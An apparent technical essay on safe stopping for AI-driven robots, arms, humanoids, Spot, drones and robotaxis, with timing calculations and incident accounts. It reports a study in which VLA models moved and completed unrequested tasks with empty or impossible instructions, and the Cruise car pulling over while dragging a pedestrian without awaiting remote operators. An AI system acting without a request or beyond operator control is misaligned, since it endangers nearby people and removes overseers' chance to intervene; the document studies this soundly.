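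In Kinetix, a simulator with tasks such as throwing and catching, Zhu and colleagues' method reached 77.2% success at a delay of four steps, compared with 62.2% for real-time chunking. At a delay of one step, the gain was only 1.8 percentage points. On real arms, the method averaged 82% success over three tasks, compared with 60% when the arm switched directly to each new chunk. Zhu and colleagues did not test real-time chunking on the real arms. The same selection with the old image reached only 64.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the newer image. The delay on their hardware was two steps at 30 Hz. If the real arms ran at that delay, the second image was only about 33 ms newer, and such a large gain from so small a time difference needs replication.

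The system always commits to the best candidate, even if all of them fit the new image badly. A designer could add a limit on the mismatch and stop the arm when every candidate exceeds it, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### Smooth motion delays the stop

In synchronous execution, the arm stops at the end of every chunk. Real-time chunking is designed to keep the arm from running out of actions, so in normal operation no chunk expires. But the spare actions that cover a late reply from the model also keep the arm moving after the model has failed.

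Suppose the model's server crashes just after the arm has switched to a new chunk, with the six-step delay from the example above. The chunk has 44 actions left, which last 0.88 seconds, so a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 44 cm before they ran out. An arm that always stopped after 25 actions would travel at most 25 cm. Longer chunks widen this gap. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a way to make longer chunks reliable so that the arm pauses less, but the arm then also acts for longer on one image.

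The delay also matters when the model is working. Nothing that appears after the camera image is taken can change the actions fixed in step 3. With a delay of 16 steps, these actions last 320 ms, and in that time the hand can travel another 16 cm towards someone who has just reached into the workspace.

The published pseudocode for real-time chunking takes the next action from the chunk without checking whether any remain, so what happens when they run out depends on the surrounding software. It would be better to use the end of each chunk for braking. In the example, a new chunk normally takes over after 31 actions. If none has arrived after 35, the controller could use the last 15 to slow the arm to a stop along its planned path. Ordinary variation in delay would then rarely interrupt the arm, and the arm would still come to a controlled stop if the model failed.

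### Holding still can crush

When a chunk of actions ends, a position-controlled arm normally holds its last target under power, which resembles a category 2 stop. This is usually safe in free space, but an arm that is pressing on something will keep applying force.

Such an arm pushes with a force of roughly F = kx, where k is its stiffness and x is its distance from its target. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, its hand has pinned someone's forearm to a table, and the last target is 2 cm lower. The arm then presses with 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg, for as long as it waits. Some controllers also add up the position error over time, so the force grows during the pause until it reaches a limit, much as openpilot's acceleration command grew while the Corolla stood still.

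Cutting the power doesn't necessarily free a person whose forearm is pinned under a robot arm. If brakes lock the joints, the robot arm stays where it is, and if there are no brakes, its weight may come down on the forearm. After contact, a better fallback is to back away a few centimetres, or to let the robot arm yield to a push while its motors support only its own weight. The controller must first detect the contact and determine which direction is clear.

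Similarly, a gripper that keeps its last closing command after it expires will go on squeezing a trapped finger. Opening the gripper would release the finger, but may cause a worse injury if the gripper is holding a pan of hot water. The right response to expiry therefore depends on what the arm is touching, which the controller cannot determine from a timeout or an empty queue.

### Arms that move without an instruction

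*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an arm controlled by instructions stays still when it has none. The tests took place in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen in which ten tasks share one layout. They used six checkpoints, or saved versions of trained models: two of GR00T N1.7 and one each of π0.5, SmolVLA, Fast-WAM and Evo-1.

Each checkpoint started from the same 200 arrangements of objects and used the same random seeds in every condition, so only the instruction changed. An arm counted as still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and stayed within 5 cm of its starting point for up to 300 steps.

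When the instruction was empty, all six checkpoints moved the arm in every episode. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes, with π0.5 the most active. SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5%, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes. All six also moved the arm when the instruction was "Do something" or "xxx".

The instruction affected which task the two GR00T checkpoints performed, but not whether the arm started moving. When they received the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. When Jang and colleagues gave them an impossible instruction, such as "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

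The training data are a plausible explanation. Every example pairs an instruction with a person's demonstration of the task, and some developers remove the moments when the robot stands still. A model trained on such edited data has no examples in which the right action is to wait.

All the tests took place in one simulated kitchen, with models tuned on this family of tasks, and none of the tasks was hazardous. The percentages might be quite different on a real robot. But no checkpoint held still in 1,200 episodes with an empty instruction, which is strong evidence against assuming that a model will wait.

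### Three attempts to keep the arm still

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the arm from starting. The first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. The second, which they call a gate, had the model generate two chunks at the start of an episode, one for the real instruction and one for an empty string. If the chunks differed by no more than normal random variation, the gate held the arm still for the whole episode. The third retrained one GR00T checkpoint with 15% of the instructions replaced by empty, neutral or random text, teaching the model to hold still for them.

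| Method | Episodes in which the arm stayed still without a task | Success on real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | 0% for all six checkpoints | Unchanged for π0.5, 1.5 to 74.5 points lower for the others |
| Gate | 96–100% for five checkpoints, 66–100% for π0.5 | 22.5 points lower for π0.5, at most 8 points lower for the others |
| Retraining, three runs | 87.5–100%, 1–57% and 25–81% | 91.5–95%, compared with 92.5% without it |

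The added sentence made three checkpoints complete more unrequested tasks. SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%. The models seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description.

Retraining worked better than the middle column suggests. In 1,800 episodes with an empty, neutral or nonsense instruction, the retrained models never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything. They failed the test for stillness mainly because small movements added up to more than 5 cm. But although they had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, they had not learned to check whether a task is possible. When an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, they always started to act, and they completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes.

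The gate was the most effective of the three, but it cannot serve as a stop button because it works only at the start of an episode. The instruction soon loses its influence on the next chunk. On the first image, 11.1% of the pairs of chunks for different instructions were close enough for the gate to treat them as the same, compared with 94.6% by step 75, when the arm had usually touched something.

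Jang and colleagues did not test what happens when someone removes the instruction partway through a task. The figure for step 75 suggests that the arm would often carry on, because by then its next actions depend mostly on the camera images.

### Putting the stop outside the model

Withholding instructions therefore does not stop such a model. Chunk expiry does not stop it either while the software keeps requesting new chunks, so something outside the model has to block its actions.

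The simplest version blocks all actions when there is no instruction. This works for an empty string if the software checks the text before anything else changes it. For example, LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, by default replaces an empty instruction for GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task." With π0.5, the block would have prevented the 188 task completions that followed an empty instruction, but not the 173 that followed "xxx", which is not an empty string.

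A block of this kind checks the instruction once, and the arm may then act on it for minutes. The instruction needs its own time limit, which new chunks cannot extend. LeRobot's deployment tool has a setting for total run time, but Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* lists the default as zero, meaning no limit. A designer should set the limit slightly longer than the task normally takes, and have the arm's controller enforce a similar one in case the computer running LeRobot freezes.

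In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a filter on the robot's computer checks each action from a remote model. If one fails, the filter discards the rest of the batch and either requests a new one or ends the run. Ending the run is safer when the fault is in the model or its camera, because the next batch may be just as bad.

Chunk expiry cannot catch a frozen camera, because the model keeps producing new chunks from the same old image. *ActFovea* (2026) tests a safeguard for this case that runs outside the model. After the safeguard detected the frozen image, the arm carried out an average of 2.0 more actions before a final stop, compared with 259.2 when the safeguard could not hold or stop the arm. A simpler version that checked only timestamps held the arm most of the time but never ended the run. With that version, an arm that was pressing on someone when the camera froze could keep pressing until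 a person intervened.

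## Legged robots and drones, which cannot simply switch off

A robot arm that loses power stays bolted to its base, but a walking humanoid falls over and a drone drops out of the air. Removing power, the usual last resort, is itself hazardous for legged robots and drones, so their fallback has to be a manoeuvre they actively perform.

A humanoid is safe only while it stands still and keeps its balance, which takes power, sensors and working software. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. The Siemens team built a conventional safety system around a humanoid to find out which part of that system the gap affects.

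### From the light curtain to the robot

The robot is a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that walks using its manufacturer's control software. It carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the space, and a light curtain guards the open side by detecting anything that crosses its row of beams. An industrial controller runs the task. No language model is involved, but the same stop could protect people from a robot that a model directs.

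The stop signal passes through five stages:

1. Someone breaks a beam of the light curtain or presses the emergency stop.
2. An input module passes the signal to a safety controller, an industrial computer designed to detect its own faults.
3. The safety controller sends a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi. It uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks every message and runs a watchdog timer on the link.
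4. A program on the G1's own computer receives the message and tells the walking software to halt.
5. The walking software brings the robot to a standstill and keeps it balanced.

If the messages stop, the watchdog timer expires and the robot halts in the same way. If the light curtain or the emergency stop halts the robot, it stays still until an operator clears the cause and acknowledges the stop on a control panel. This prevents the kind of restart that happened in DrivingBench, where a late command set Grok's car moving again.

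The G1 also stops for obstacles that its laser scanner detects. Ding and colleagues leave this function out of their safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is.

### How long the stop takes

Ding and colleagues label each timing value in the chain by its source. Specified values come from a data sheet, configured values are equipment settings, and measured values come from the researchers' own tests.

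| Stage | Time | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Specified |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms | Measured |
| Watchdog expires if no message arrives | Up to 192 ms | Configured |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
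| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured |

The labels matter because the last value is by far the largest and the least certain. The equipment enforces the 192 ms limit, but the one second that the robot takes to stop is only the longest time seen so far, with nothing to enforce it.

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. This is the sum of the upper values when the wireless link is working normally (11 + 10 + 40 + 39 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,120 ms). If the link fails just as someone breaks a beam, the watchdog limit replaces the 39 ms and the total rises to 1,273 ms, which is the figure a designer should use.

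The team also tested link failure by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the cable behind it and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Ding and colleagues say this matches the watchdog limit plus the stopping time, but those add up to at most 1.19 seconds, about a tenth of a second less than the slowest trial.

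None of the 12 trials ended in a fall. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it rules out only fall rates above about 22%. The team has not yet reported the robot's stopping distance at different speeds or how often the system stops it unnecessarily.

### Why harder braking can make the stop worse

The stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it must first put that foot down where it can balance, because freezing immediately would generally make it fall.

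Braking harder shortens the stop, but braking too hard causes a jolt that the balancing software cannot correct, and the robot topples. When space is short, a designer can therefore increase the deceleration *a* in the distance formula only as far as the robot can stay balanced.

A slow stop also takes up floor space. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

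S = KT + C

K is a person's assumed approach speed, 1.6 m/s when walking. T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand could reach through the curtain before a beam detects it. C is 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

With T = 1.1 s and an illustrative d = 30 mm, the distance is 1.76 + 0.13 = 1.89 m. With the longer time of 1.27 s, it is about 2.2 m. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, so the curtain may have to stand well outside the workspace, or the robot may have to keep away from the open side.

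The formula also assumes a stationary hazard, but a G1 walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could cover another 0.6 m before it stopped. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's speed and the points it walks to.

### What an assessor can certify

An assessor can use established methods to evaluate everything from the light curtain to the safety controller, but those methods do not cover what happens once the stop message reaches the robot.

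The Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as their reference has two contactors and an estimated dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. The contactors account for a fifth of that rate. On the G1, a receiving program and the balancing software replace the contactors, and nobody has a failure rate for either, so the chain as a whole has no rating. The team has not yet calculated failure rates for the parts of its own equipment that can be assessed.

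The receiving program follows a common industrial standard, but it can't be safety-rated because it runs on the G1's ordinary computer. A safety-rated computer would solve that problem, but the balancing software would still have to work during the stop and for as long as the robot remains standing, which is the harder problem.

One partial remedy is a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced standstill and begins stopping it before that becomes impossible. Such a monitor might well prevent falls, but Ding and colleagues point out that it gives a probability learned from data, which does not by itself satisfy an assessor.

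They tentatively compare the G1's halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems closer, because the robot keeps its power on after stopping. They leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot behaves internally during a stop.

Other manufacturers still fit a button that cuts the power, and rely on the operator to deal with the consequences. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* for Kangaroo, another legged robot, tells operators to secure it with a crane or other support before they use the emergency stop. That is practical in a laboratory, but not for a robot working among people, where there is no crane. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* warn that the legs of the company's RBQ robot do not lock when the power goes off, so it can slide on slopes, stairs and slippery floors. The company advises against using the button for everyday stops.

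### A standard in preparation

No published ISO standard covers these robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its description of a proposed standard for them that the driverless truck standard excludes robots that balance actively, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the service robot standard does not apply to industrial sites.

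The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a full draft (stage 30.20). A wider enquiry normally follows before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 for a European version.

ISO's summary defines the robots as ones that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which is the property that causes the fail-passive gap. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction only a human operator controls, but it would seem to cover a humanoid steered by a language model in a factory. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. The summary does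 not cover how a robot should stop, which is what a designer most needs to know.

### When commands to a Unitree robot cease

The Siemens watchdog monitors the link to the safety controller, so it would not detect that a language model had stopped responding. Whether the robot stops in that case depends on the movement command itself. In Unitree's development kit for the G1, a velocity command includes a duration, which has defaulted to one second, the same as on the Fourier humanoids. If no new command arrives before that time runs out, the robot stops walking and stays on its feet.

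The kit has also offered a continuous mode, which sets the duration to 864,000 seconds, or ten days. This is convenient for a person holding a remote control, but for a harness it amounts to no expiry, because a robot walking at 0.5 m/s would cover 30 metres for every minute the model sent no new command. Software versions differ, so a developer should check both values in the installed version and prevent the model from using continuous mode.

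### Spot can sit down

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has to balance while it walks, but it can sit. Once its body is resting on the ground, its motors can lose power without making it fall. Spot can therefore reach a fail-passive state if its software keeps working long enough for it to sit down.

Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation* requires Spot's commands for walking at a set speed, following a path, placing the feet and docking to include an end time, after which they expire. According to the errors listed in Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.robot_command* (2023), the robot rejects a command that arrives after its end time or whose end time is too far in the future. A ten-day command like Unitree's would presumably fail.

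The harness should also expose Spot's stop command to the model, but not its freeze command. The stop command makes a walking robot stand. The freeze command holds every joint at its current position with no balancing control, so a robot frozen in mid-stride might topple. The names are so similar that a language model could easily pick the wrong one.

If Spot receives a stop command while its arm is opening a heavy door, the arm gives way and lets the door close, possibly on someone in the doorway. When an obstacle stops Spot, it may start moving again without a new command once the path clears, which matters if people are nearby. The command's end time limits how long Spot can wait before resuming, which is another reason to set an early one.

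### Two ways to cut the power

Spot's emergency-stop service can cut motor power immediately or after the robot sits down. Boston Dynamics recommends letting the robot sit first where possible, because an abrupt cut makes it drop. An immediate cut still makes sense if the legs are trapping someone, or if the walking software is malfunctioning, since the robot needs that software to sit down.

A separate command for switching Spot off safely also makes the robot sit first. If Spot is on a staircase, it may walk down before it sits, so it may keep moving for a while even if someone sent the command because it was behaving strangely. The program can instead force Spot to sit where it is, but on stairs that could make it fall.

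The emergency-stop heartbeat does not depend on the model either. The client code from Boston Dynamics (2023) sends it from a background thread, which runs independently of the rest of the program, at intervals of a third of the timeout. With a nine-second timeout, the thread sends a heartbeat every three seconds, even if the model produces no output for an hour.

A developer can connect the two by supplying a function that the thread calls before each check-in. The check-ins end if the function returns false, but the default function always returns true. A harness could supply one that returns false when the model has not finished a decision in 30 seconds, which would add the check for progress that an ordinary heartbeat lacks.

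However, a missed heartbeat cuts the robot's motor power, which may make it fall. It would be better for the harness to request the stop that makes the robot sit before cutting power, and to keep the missed heartbeat as a backup. The client code also has an optional second timeout for cutting power, presumably to give the robot time to sit.

Restarting the harness can also make the robot collapse. Boston Dynamics explains that when a program changes the emergency-stop configuration while the motors are on, the robot behaves as if it had received an immediate cut. The client code's registration step also sends a cut. If the harness crashes and restarts automatically while Spot is standing, the robot could therefore fall just as the connection recovers. The restart routine should first check that Spot is sitting.

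### A response in stages

Spot's newer software can respond in stages when a program stops checking in. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes policies, each with a list of actions and a timer that resets when the program checks in. In its example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to walk back the way it came after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60.

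This suits a slow model better than a single timeout does, because a short delay does no harm and only a long one ends the mission. It also lets a designer give the model a separate timer, which the harness resets only when the model finishes a decision, while the emergency-stop heartbeat keeps checking the connection.

The stages still need to suit the site. In the example, Spot has ten seconds to return before its motors lose power. At 1 m/s it covers at most ten metres, so on a longer route it would end up sitting partway, perhaps in a doorway. The return is also a movement nobody has just ordered, and it may surprise someone who has come to see why the robot stopped. The service is optional, and Spot can operate without any policy.

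A program that goes silent can also lose control of the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, only the program that holds the robot's lease may command it, and the lease becomes stale if the program stops renewing it. Another program may then take over, after which the robot rejects the first program's commands. A late command from a model would be rejected only in that case, because if no other program has taken over, the lease becomes valid again as soon as the first one reconnects. A harness that renews the lease in the background would keep it valid while the model is silent.

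### Hovering on a draining battery

A drone can stop in midair only by hovering, which uses power continuously and depends on sensors that measure its position. Most drones that accept commands from an outside computer fly with an autopilot, software that keeps them stable and follows those commands. The two main open-source autopilots are PX4 and ArduPilot.

PX4 requires an outside computer to send commands, or messages that confirm it is still in control, more than twice a second. If these stop, PX4 leaves external control after a timeout, which is one second by default. A setting determines whether the drone then holds its position, lands, returns to its launch point or hands control to a pilot with a transmitter. The usual default is to hand control to the pilot, which helps little if nobody is holding the transmitter.

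ArduPilot's drone software allows more time. A drone taking velocity commands from an outside computer stops and hovers if no new command arrives within three seconds. A separate failsafe can make the drone return or land if the ground station's heartbeat signal stops, but on many versions the operator has to switch it on. Operators can change these values on both autopilots, so the settings on the drone matter more than the published defaults.

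| Speed | Distance with a 1 s timeout | Distance with a 3 s timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.25 m | 3.25 m |
| 3 m/s | 5.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 5 m/s | 11.25 m | 21.25 m |

These distances include braking at an assumed 2 m/s² and leave out wind and any delay before braking.

No large language model can be relied on to send commands twice a second, so with PX4 a program on the drone has to repeat the model's last command. This defeats the timeout, as it did on the wheeled robots. If the program repeats a velocity, the drone keeps flying until it hits something. If it repeats a position, the drone flies there and hovers, so positions are safer for a slow model, provided that the route is clear.

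A drone can hover for only a limited time, because it must keep enough energy to land. If the battery can power the drone for t_b more minutes, the flight to a landing place takes t_r minutes, and the operator wants a reserve of t_m minutes, the drone can hover for at most t_b − t_r − t_m minutes. With six minutes of battery, a two-minute flight to the landing place and a one-minute reserve, it can hover for three minutes. It must then leave whether or not the model has answered. A headwind on the way to the landing place increases t_r and so reduces the hover time.

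The alternatives to hovering are also hazardous. Landing immediately uses the least energy but puts the drone down on whatever is below it, which may be water, a road or a person. A return flight usually begins with a climb, which clears trees and people outdoors but drives the drone into the ceiling indoors. A designer has to choose based on where the drone will fly, and a drone that flies both indoors and outdoors needs two settings.

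Sinha and colleagues' planner avoids unnecessary hovering by letting the drone fly on while the language model decides, keeping its alternative landing sites within reach. If the model is too slow, the drone should commit to one of those sites before the planner's fixed time limit runs out.

### Ten seconds of silence near a person

Suppose a language model commands a G1, a Spot and a drone to move forward at 1 m/s, then sends nothing more for ten seconds. A person is standing three metres ahead of each machine. The commands to the G1 and Spot last one second, the drone uses ArduPilot's three-second timeout, and no harness repeats the model's last command. Assume that the G1 takes one second to stop, that the other two brake at 2 m/s², and that none of them detects the person.

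| Time since the command | G1 | Spot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Command expires after 1 m | Command expires after 1 m | Still flying, 2 m from the person |
| 2 s | Balancing, 1.5 m from the person | Standing, 1.75 m from the person | Still flying, 1 m from the person |
| 3 s | No change | No change | Reaches the person as the timeout expires |
| 10 s | No change | Records an event, if it uses the example policy and only the model's decisions reset the timer | Hovering, if it is still in the air |

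The drone has the worst result because of its timeout. With PX4's one-second timeout and a setting that makes it hold its position, it would stop 1.75 metres away. With a three-second timeout, it would have to fly no faster than about 0.6 m/s to stay a metre clear. Project Fetch had the same error, a time limit too long for the space, but here a default setting causes it.

The G1 stops in time, but it can still fall for as long as it stands there, if its balancing software fails or the person bumps into it. If a rigid body 1.3 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 m/s. A limp robot would partly fold up, so it would probably land more slowly and closer to its feet. Anyone within about 1.3 metres could still be hit. The person is about 1.5 metres away, so one step forward would put them within range.

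The Siemens safety system would add little at this stage. If the person crossed a light curtain, the safety controller would order the robot to stop, but the robot would already have stopped. The controller would, however, prevent it from setting off again. The G1 has no safer state to move to unless someone supports it.

Spot can sit and switch off its motors, after which a software fault can't make it walk or fall. But with the example policy, it would first try to walk back after 15 seconds. Near a person, it would be safer for Spot to sit instead. It would need to do so slowly and with a warning sound, because its folding legs can pinch a hand.

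A drone that hovers at head height while it waits keeps its propellers turning beside the person. If it lost power three metres up, it would hit the ground at about 7.7 m/s. Landing would remove both risks, but only if the person stayed out from under the drone.

The model's answer then arrives at ten seconds, based on an image from before the silence. If the harness gives the answer a new end time, Spot accepts it as a fresh command. So does the G1, because an expired walking command needs no acknowledgement, unlike a stop from the Siemens safety controller. ArduPilot also acts on the next velocity it receives if the drone is still under external control. By then the person may have walked up to the machine to see what is wrong, so the harness should discard the answer and send the model a new image.

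## Robotaxis: stopping in the lane or pulling over

Robotaxis run on software built for driving, not on a general-purpose language model. But they stop automatically among other traffic, so they provide evidence on where such a stop should end. In DrivingBench, the Corolla braked wherever it was when a command expired, which is acceptable in an empty car park. On a street, stopping this way can block an ambulance. Pulling over can be even worse, as a collision in San Francisco showed in October 2023.

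### What counts as a safe stop

Vehicle standards call the safe state of an automated car its minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to when it cannot complete a trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. The reasons for stopping include a mechanical breakdown and a failure of the driving system. BSI's earlier, stricter definition, from January 2020, described a state that minimised the likelihood of a collision.

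A car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road can meet the newer definition of a "minimal risk condition", because it is stable and stationary and may be less likely to crash than one driving with a failed sensor. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest risk, despite its name. He adds that J3016, the document from the engineering society SAE that defines the term, expressly excludes safety from its scope.

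A car that has to stop can brake as hard as possible, slow down gently in its lane, or drive on to somewhere out of traffic. The distances below are for a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with assumed decelerations of 8 and 4 m/s² and no delay before braking.

| Choice | Distance travelled | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 12 m | The vehicle behind may hit the car |
| Stop in lane | 24 m | The car stands in traffic and blocks the road |
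| Pull over | As far as the next free space | The car may hit or drag something it has not detected |

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, since December 2022 for braking too hard and getting stuck on the road. NHTSA says both can increase the risk of a crash. San Francisco had also complained about Cruise cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. Cruise therefore had good reasons to move stopped cars out of the way.

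### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

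| Time | Car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 2.5 m/s | The woman steps onto the crossing, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 s | 6.0 m/s | She leaves the car's lane, then stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | 7.9 m/s | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | 8.2 m/s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | 8.5 m/s | The car sends braking and steering commands |
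| 0 s | 8.3 m/s | Its front bumper hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | From 0 | It sets off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | At most 3.4 m/s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | At most 3.4 m/s | The software detects the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | 0 | The car comes to rest, with a tyre on at least one of her legs |

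The car dragged her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph). She survived with severe injuries. If the wheel slip had not triggered a stop, the car might have continued pulling over for up to 30 m.

Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The distance formula gives the same result. At 8.2 m/s, braking at an assumed 7 m/s² takes 4.8 m, which leaves 1.8 m of the available space, enough for a delay of about 0.2 seconds. The car took more than half a second to send its braking command and covered about 4.4 m in that time.

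Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These limits matter more for questions of who knew what than for speeds and times, which presumably come from the car's recorded data. Both commissioned reports also exclude safety engineering, so most of the criticisms of the car's design below are Koopman's.

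### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software kept the car where it was after some collisions and pulled it out of traffic after others. In this case, the software recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over, although the front bumper had hit the woman.

The Cruise car had worked out the point of impact from tracking data collected just before the collision. At such close range, the car's body hid much of the woman from its laser scanners, and the software had last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. Exponent also found that the car was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, so moving probably had little benefit.

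The car still had evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The spinning wheel was another sign, but the software took two seconds to react to it and three more to stop the car. A check that cut power as soon as the wheels turned much faster than the car moved would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

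Exponent reported no hardware or software fault. The software worked as designed, but it misclassified the scene, and a correct classification would have kept the car in place. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without permission from a remote operator, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away and then lost track of her in a collision. His argument is more convincing than the conclusion that the rule was sound and only the perception failed.

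The operators had almost no chance to intervene, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and setting off again. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover had already begun, and one account describes staff seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited ten seconds, they would have had time to forbid the move, though the car would have briefly blocked a lane on a city street at half past nine in the evening.

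In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall because its collision software could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to the company's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes. Fortune (2024), citing documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that Cruise had at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman, and not that it then dragged her. That omission would have made the automatic response look like a success.

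### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

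Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is making the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. They also had a plausible purpose that day, because police officers were directing traffic at some junctions and a car following the four-way rule might have driven against their signals.

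On the day of the outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Suppose staff can answer at most 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes for its answer. The backlog grows more slowly only when so many cars are waiting that few are left to send new requests.

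Remote confirmation works well when cars need help at different times. In a power failure, hundreds need it at once, and the waiting cars slow the others down. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo acknowledges that slow responses added to the congestion in some cases, but it does not publish the number of requests or the waiting times. Based on later public hearings, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of *Fast Company*'s review of city records, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to clear from the road by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed a fire crew by several minutes on its way to the burning substation.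 City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

These figures are second-hand, and some of the long stops must have been ordinary traffic jams. If all of them had happened at dark signals, that would be roughly one for every four or five signals crossed, which is hard to call occasional. Even at the minimum of two minutes each, the 1,600 long stops add up to more than 53 hours.

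Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively" and with fewer confirmation requests. It is also revising the confirmation procedure to suit a larger fleet and improving its emergency plans.

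This should help in the next power failure, but it may help less in a different emergency, such as a flood or an earthquake, that again makes every car request help at once. In its account, Waymo does not mention a time limit on waiting for an answer. With such a limit, a car that had received no answer for a minute could look for a free space at the kerb by itself, before the company had to order the whole fleet off the road.

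### The stoppages of 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Baidu, which operates them, had no immediate comment, and the police said only that the cause was a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Another passenger was stuck for more than 90 minutes among heavy lorries, according to Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*. The police recorded no injuries.

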